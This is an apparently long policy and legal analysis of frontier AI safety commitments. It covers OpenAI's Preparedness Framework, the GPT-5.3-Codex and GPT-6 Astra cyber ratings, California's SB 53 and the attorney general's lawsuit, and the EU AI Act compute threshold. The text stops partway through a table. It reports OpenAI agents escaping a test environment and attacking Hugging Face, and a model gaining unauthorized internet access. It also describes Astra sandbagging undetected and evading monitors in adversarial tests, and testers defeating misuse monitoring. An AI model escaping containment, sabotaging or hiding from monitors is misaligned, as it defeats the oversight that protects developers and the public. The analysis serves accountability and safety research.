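OpenAI relied on three tests of hacking ability, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. One consists of puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. Another, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, simulates networks that the model must attack in several stages. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the preset level on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

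A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16). This is a sensible way to look for abilities that a company wants to rule out, but a pass does not show that the model succeeds reliably.

OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack and respond. The model also solved none of the harder multi-stage attacks set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, which was evidence that it had not reached that level. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High and was acting as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted this qualification when he wrote that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity"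 (Fortune, 2026).

The precaution led OpenAI to add safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used other AI systems to monitor conversations, and required people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to evade an important part of the monitoring and found six methods that worked on every example they had been given. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another general method in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that it could release the model and fix the gaps later, because attackers who got past one layer would still face others. That conclusion was also a matter of judgment, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

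### Three passages in the framework

The Midas Project's complaint concerned another danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might disable OpenAI's internal monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. Three passages of the framework bear on when OpenAI must guard against this.

| Passage | What it provides | Role of long-range autonomy |
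|---|---|---|
| Safeguards listed for High cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment, at the High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment" | None mentioned |
| Risks listed for High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass technical controls could undermine OpenAI's management of all other risks | Part of the description of the danger |
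| Entry for long-range autonomy, in a separate table of research topics | A misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" | Subject of the entry, but not a stated condition |

OpenAI relied on the second passage. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that its wording could suggest that every High cyber model needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. It had intended to require them only when such a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. This reading fits the safeguards' purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to carry out a complicated escape. OpenAI could also point out that the safeguards column is headed "guidelines" and that the autonomy entry appears under "Potential response".

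The first passage is nevertheless hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It begins with "Require" and sets one condition, large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI attached conditions to other items in the same table, so it could have made autonomy a condition here too. The second passage explains why the combination would be dangerous, but that explanation doesn't by itself limit the duty to the combination.

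The third passage weakens OpenAI's position further. Read literally, it required a misalignment report for GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not the model was autonomous. That reading is awkward because OpenAI had already treated several models as High in biology, and each of them would have needed a report too. The passage may apply only to models with long-range autonomy, but then any such model that was High in cybersecurity would need a misalignment report anyway, and the first passage would add little on OpenAI's reading.

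Several outside readers saw no ambiguity in OpenAI's criteria. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as saying that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better than its wording, and Schauer's skilled driver could make the same argument about the speed limit.

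### Who had to prove what about autonomy

A third reading gives all three passages some effect. In an appendix, OpenAI lists five claims a developer could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. On this reading, the duty applied to GPT-5.3-Codex from the start, and OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

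OpenAI would have found that difficult, because the appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy and the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust ones. It relied instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts. Months of monitoring its staff's use of Codex suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI said it would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

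OpenAI thus used two different burdens of proof for the same model. It treated hacking ability as present because it could not rule it out, but long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. The two abilities overlap, since OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from beginning to end, and the framework gives a cyberattack as an example of what a model with long-range autonomy might carry out. They are not identical, because a person might still choose the target and direct the work, but if the model's hacking ability was uncertain, its long-range autonomy probably was too.

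Outside testers had also seen some warning signs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave it an average best score of 0.88 out of 1 on tasks in which it was told to sabotage another model, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that gains like this may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability to do harm. The tasks were short and the model was following instructions, so the results don't show that it could or would sabotage OpenAI's research unnoticed.

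Anthropic had also been under pressure to resolve such doubts in its own favour. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, quotes Holden Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy, did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

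Replacing the words with a number would not have removed the problem. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI had not specified which models the limit covered, and it argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### What Senate Bill 53 requires

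The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's figure. Developers must include later training in the total, so the law would cover a model built with 8 × 10^25 operations and improved with another 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law has the most extensive duties for companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

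These large developers must:

- publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and review them before a release or extensive internal use;
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
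- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following the framework.

Developers of any size whose models pass the compute threshold must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

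The law's ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its framework, it could avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for failing to comply. Its good faith might reduce that penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

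A court would have to decide how to read the framework, and the law offers no guidance. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. They also tend to give defendants the benefit of the doubt when a law imposes a penalty, because people need fair warning of what the law forbids. OpenAI would have a weak claim to that protection, since it wrote the framework itself.

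Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law does not specify whether running a model without required safeguards for a month counts as one violation or many. If it counts as one, the maximum penalty is tiny for OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion.

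### Whether the statute sets a threshold of its own

SB 53 contains several numerical thresholds, but crossing one does not require a company to stop or to add a safeguard. The compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies the law covers. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The law gives no probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable. After a dangerous event, it automatically requires only reports.

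Each company therefore decides what to measure, where to set the limit and what to do at that limit, and California law penalizes it for doing something else. A developer could promise only that senior staff will meet to discuss any model above its threshold, and it would keep that promise as long as they met.

A developer can also keep its more demanding promises outside the law's reach. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the detailed commitments, remained voluntary. Companies may also rewrite their frameworks. If OpenAI had amended the disputed passage and published a justification, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given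 how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The policy writer Dean Ball has defended this flexibility, arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. That is a fair objection to fixing a test score in a statute, but a weaker one to having somebody other than the developer write the standards. Gallagher points to US accounting rules, which an expert body writes while a federal regulator supervises it, and notes that no independent body could settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a release.

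New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a legal threshold with a duty not to release, although courts would have had to interpret the standard afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's, and the final law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It is stricter than SB 53 because companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

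### The attorney general's lawsuit

In February 2026 the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

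Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of that attack in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

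The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Press accounts of the suit focus on the July attack and other incidents during testing, not on the February release. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of endangering a considerable number of people. He seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

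Those orders probably matter more than the size of the fines. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty when a developer breaks its framework, but it has no provision for a court order to change how the developer works. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI wrote about High models or what it meant by "in conjunction with". But the state must prove that the testing itself unreasonably endangered the public, which may be harder than proving that a safeguard was missing.

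OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the suit was filed.

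### Whether an injured person could rely on the promise

Suppose an OpenAI agent used internally without the disputed safeguards escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The patient cannot sue for the penalty in SB 53 but can still sue for negligence, because the law leaves existing rights and remedies in place. A court might treat a breach of SB 53 as negligence per se, although OpenAI itself would have written the rule it broke.

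The patient would certainly want to show the jury the framework. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court considered how much weight a company's own safety rules should have. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store, and her lawyers introduced the company's employee manuals, which included procedures for spills. The judge told the jury that a violation of these rules was evidence of the degree of care Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. The jury assessed her damages at $600,000 and reduced them to $420,000 because she was partly at fault.

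The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Jurors may consider a company's rules along with the other evidence, but they must judge ordinary care by what a reasonable person would do, not by what the defendant thought necessary. Wal-Mart might have chosen to be more careful than the law required. If courts turned every internal rule into a legal minimum, careful companies would have a reason to write weaker rules or none.

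OpenAI could make the same argument about its framework, especially as it described its treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex as precautionary. But jurors know from experience how a shop should deal with a wet floor, not how a developer should contain AI agents. With few other standards available, they would probably give a developer's own framework more weight. Indiana's decision does not bind California's courts, which have been more willing to use such rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules were admissible as evidence of what due care requires.

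The patient would still have to prove that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented the injury. Someone harmed by a criminal's misuse of the public version of GPT-5.3-Codex would gain little from the Midas Project's argument, because the disputed safeguards concern OpenAI's internal use.

The patient might also argue that OpenAI's promise created a duty. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies to anyone who undertakes to provide another with services that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. A company that agrees to inspect a factory's lifts, for example, may be liable to a worker injured because it inspected them carelessly. The worker must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the company had taken over a duty the factory owed to the worker, or that the factory or the worker relied on the inspection.

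This fits a safety framework poorly. OpenAI would say that in testing and guarding its own models it was not performing a service for anyone else. Even if a court disagreed, leaving out a promised safeguard does not obviously increase the risk over never having promised it. Reliance would be the patient's best argument if the hospital had read OpenAI's assurances and decided it did not need stronger defences of its own, but few hospitals are likely to have done so. California's Supreme Court has also applied section 324A cautiously. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), it rejected claims against Dow Chemical by women with silicone breast implants. The court reasoned that Dow Chemical had researched silicone for the implants' maker but had not undertaken to make the implants safe.

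Section 324A also covers only physical harm to people or their property. An injured patient would meet that requirement, but a company that lost data or had to close its website for a week probably would not. Cyberattacks more often cause data loss and outages than physical harm.

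## GPT-6 Astra: a model at the level where the framework said to halt

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at that level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In August it had paused some of Astra's training but continued the rest. OpenAI does not appear to have published the standard those safeguards had to meet by the start of December. It held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, although no published threshold clearly required it to.

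### A halt with a condition

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop ways to exploit them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

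The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards a Critical model needs. The clause doesn't require the company to build, test or publish them. However, another passage requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Development may therefore resume once the company has written a standard and believes that its safeguards are good enough.

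The framework contains no standard for Critical models. For High models, an appendix lists the security practices that OpenAI requires and gives examples of safeguards against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI seems to have meant to add a Critical standard, since it wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model".

The framework also leaves unclear when the halt begins and what it stops. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards before making a formal finding, but the framework leaves open whether a suspected crossing also starts the halt. "Further development" could cover all training, or only training that makes the model more capable. The framework also sets no deadline, whereas FirstEnergy would have had 36 hours to shut down Davis-Besse after finding a leak through the pressure boundary.

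### Whether the July models were already Critical

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They also broke into four other services, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, Nathan Calvin and Tyler Johnston, thought OpenAI had now reached the Critical level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to say much more about "how this threshold works".

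Johnston also suggested that OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that the definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind. But that condition applies only to the first way of reaching Critical. The second way fits the incident better, because the models reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, a word the framework does not define. It would be harder to deny that the attack was novel, because the framework gives the use of previously unknown flaws as an example of a novel operation.

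OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after its review. On 7 August it wrote that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It later called Astra its first Critical model, so it evidently did not rate the unreleased July model Critical either, but it gave no reasons for this in its announcements about Astra.

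The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence of its February release. The company had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards against misalignment because it lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston pointed out that the July models clearly had that autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Monitoring is one of the main protections against misalignment. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

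### From suspicion to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, first raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) details the pauses in training, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the level.

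| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Limits of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the incident | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Restarted some work fairly quickly under new controls |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Continued work that met them |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold | Continued smaller-scale training and testing |
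| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | Kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Kept the restriction on advanced security work |

The main work that OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

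Whether this was the halt the framework required depends on how one reads the clause. If a suspected crossing is enough to trigger it and "further development" means all training, OpenAI did not comply, because some of Astra's training continued in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

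OpenAI could answer that it announced stricter controls as soon as it suspected the model had crossed the threshold, and stopped any work that did not meet them. This is a sensible way to reduce danger, since stopping a training run that is already well protected achieves little. But if the framework is read this way, a company with a list of controls ready would never have to stop, and outsiders would have to trust that the list was strict enough.

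On another reading, the duty began only when OpenAI made a formal finding on 1 September. By then the company thought its safeguards were sufficient, so the clause may never have required a pause. OpenAI did more in August than it had to under this reading. The reading would also let a company delay its finding until it was ready to proceed. OpenAI restarted the run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before the formal finding.

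It is also hard to tell whether the threshold caused the pauses. Forlini reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing, and that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for pausing. On 1 September it said it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. OpenAI might have paused even if its framework had no Critical threshold.

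One of the new procedures is much clearer than the halt clause. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

### Evidence for the Critical designation

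Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop ways to exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while producing far less text.

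Neither test could settle whether Astra was Critical, because the definition concerns unknown flaws. However, Astra found and used two unknown flaws during the V8 test, which is more relevant. In assessments led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. The experts tested Astra with the access OpenAI gives to approved security researchers, not the version that most customers use. This is the right way to measure a dangerous ability, since a refusal would hide it.

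One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same to others. It was reasonable to infer that it could, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software. OpenAI appears to have chosen caution where doubt remained. It should have explained why it judged the July model differently, since that model had helped attack a real company.

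In November OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI also said the model had helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model, so these results don't prove that Astra could do as much.

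### Evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI published three main comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of disallowed cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests |
| Tests with an attempt on out-of-scope targets | 56% | None | Simulation using very hard tasks, with cyber safeguards not intervening |
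| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour | Baseline | About half as many | Simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |

A jailbreak is an attempt to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of these attempts, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), although real attempts are not independent. Someone who gets past the refusals must also avoid separate classifiers and OpenAI's account monitoring, so the 91.5% refusal rate measures only one layer of protection.

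For the second comparison, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that the July agents had been taking. It added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it struggled with its assigned task. Astra never did, but how reassuring that is depends partly on the number of tests. For example, 100 tests without an attempt would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate of almost 3%.

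A larger problem is that OpenAI designed the test after the July incident and had made respecting such restrictions a focus of Astra's training. The result is good evidence that OpenAI corrected a known failure, but weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

The fall in flags is harder to interpret because Astra, as OpenAI acknowledged, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Some of the fall could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

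### Whether the risk was "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It had a reasonable case, since the model was much harder to misuse than its predecessor, monitors could stop suspicious activity, and only a few testers had access for advanced security work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first and accepted this.

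The framework, however, calls for OpenAI to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. In its posts of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI gave results but not the thresholds they had to reach. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one, or what figure would have delayed the release.

The framework also covers models that can undermine their safeguards. If OpenAI discovers this ability in a High or Critical model, the company's case for the safeguards should be "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". In adversarial tests, Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

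OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of Astra hiding secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and the model broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These points mostly concern what Astra tends to do, but the framework's entry also covers what it can do. OpenAI therefore needed to show that its other protections would still work if a monitor failed. However, this entry, like the one on long-range autonomy, is only a "Potential response" and may not strictly bind OpenAI.

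OpenAI also reported that later tests indicated the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That supports releasing Astra to customers, but it also shows that OpenAI's own test environment lacked safeguards it needed. At the Critical level, the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development as well.

### The unpublished standard and the promised rewrite

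Before the release, OpenAI had described many of its new controls, including stronger isolation, encryption and monitoring. It had also said that the safeguards must cover both misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. But it does not seem to have published a standard for Critical models like the one for High models, which lists practices an auditor could check, such as requiring several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI may have specified such a standard internally, which would satisfy the wording of the halt clause, but outsiders could not have known how demanding it was or whether OpenAI had adjusted it to fit the release.

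OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching the Critical level, but that update was also late. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September it was still working out how to codify its new practices. No new version appears to have come out by the beginning of December, by which time OpenAI had released two Critical models. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team behind the framework in July and described the move as streamlining.

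OpenAI had good reasons to rewrite the document. The company had written most of it before models could cause serious harm during testing, and the July incident revealed a gap in its monitoring. But a company that writes its Critical standard after releasing a Critical model can choose a standard the model already meets.

California's SB 53 might not help enforce the halt clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's. It described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI could argue that the halt clause was one of these voluntary practices, and a court would have to decide which document the law required the company to follow.

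### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite controls meant to prevent it. OpenAI then made its most extensive halt, although no capability threshold required it. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

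The incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under new security requirements. It is evidence that the safeguards during development still had a serious gap. It is weaker evidence about Astra's public release, for which OpenAI relied on a different mix of protections.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October. OpenAI shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it had held back because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards".

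The framework's High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas these tests concerned how it behaved. The closest published rule requires sufficient safeguards. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also Critical, which seems likely for a successor to Astra, poor alignment results could have meant its safeguards were insufficient. But OpenAI can also rely on monitoring or on limits on what a model can access, and the framework has no passing score for alignment. The company could probably have argued for a release without breaking any published limit.

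OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers two days after confirming that the model had crossed a published threshold, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over results for which it had published no limit. The decision to withhold is better evidence that OpenAI will give up something valuable for safety. Like LeMessurier at Citicorp Center, the company acted although no rule set a level at which it had to. But if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra, critics could not have cited a published limit.

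OpenAI later acknowledged that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It responded by proposing limits for all developers.

### Reviews at each stage

In November OpenAI explained how it now decides whether a model may advance. Its process has three stages, and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next:

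- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments without live internet access, because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment.
- In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and it may gain access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code.
- In external deployment, OpenAI makes the model available to people and organisations outside the company.

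Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. They don't have to wait for a model to cross a capability threshold, so a dangerous model that falls just short of Critical should still face scrutiny. But OpenAI again decides what counts as "sufficient". The company has also built a control system that can stop further output from models in research within 35 seconds of an order, which makes a decision to halt easier to carry out.

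OpenAI wants to support these decisions with safety cases, structured arguments about a system's risks that are backed by evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would reverse the burden of proof, because staff would have to justify continuing even if nobody had found that a threshold had been crossed. But OpenAI called full safety cases "aspirational" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also decides whether to accept its own safety cases, whereas a British nuclear operator must persuade a regulator.

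Outsiders will be able to examine some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as assessors. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In the same week as OpenAI's announcement, California's attorney general announced the state's lawsuit and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

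In September Sam Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessing organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

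thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Under the terms that Apollo described, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

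## The European Union's compute threshold and its rule on acceptable risk

OpenAI judged for itself whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough. In the European Union, the developer of such a model must also answer to a regulator. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but may still release it. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which allows them to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, by criteria they write themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers and restrict sales of their models.

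### A presumption that the developer may contest

Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and could do significant harm across the Union, for example to public health or security. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because they are hard to measure directly, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. The European Commission's *Article 51* (text as amended to 27 July 2026) states that a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models.

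The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. With the notice, the developer may argue that "exceptionally" the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must be about what the model can do, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines by Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog. For example, a company whose expensive model turned out much weaker than its rivals' could submit test results showing this. The Commission must reject an argument it finds insufficient, and the model then remains classified as posing systemic risk.

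The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as it does under a cannot-rule-out rule. But the developer can present its case, whereas Schauer's skilled driver could not escape a speeding fine by proving that he was driving safely.

A model can also enter the category with less compute. Developers must report any model that has high-impact capabilities, however they trained it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

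### A training budget that crosses the line

The Act counts all of a model's training together, so a model can cross the threshold at a late stage. Developers often estimate the compute for a stage of training as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and a token is a word or part of a word. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and a main training run of 14 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

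| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 84% |
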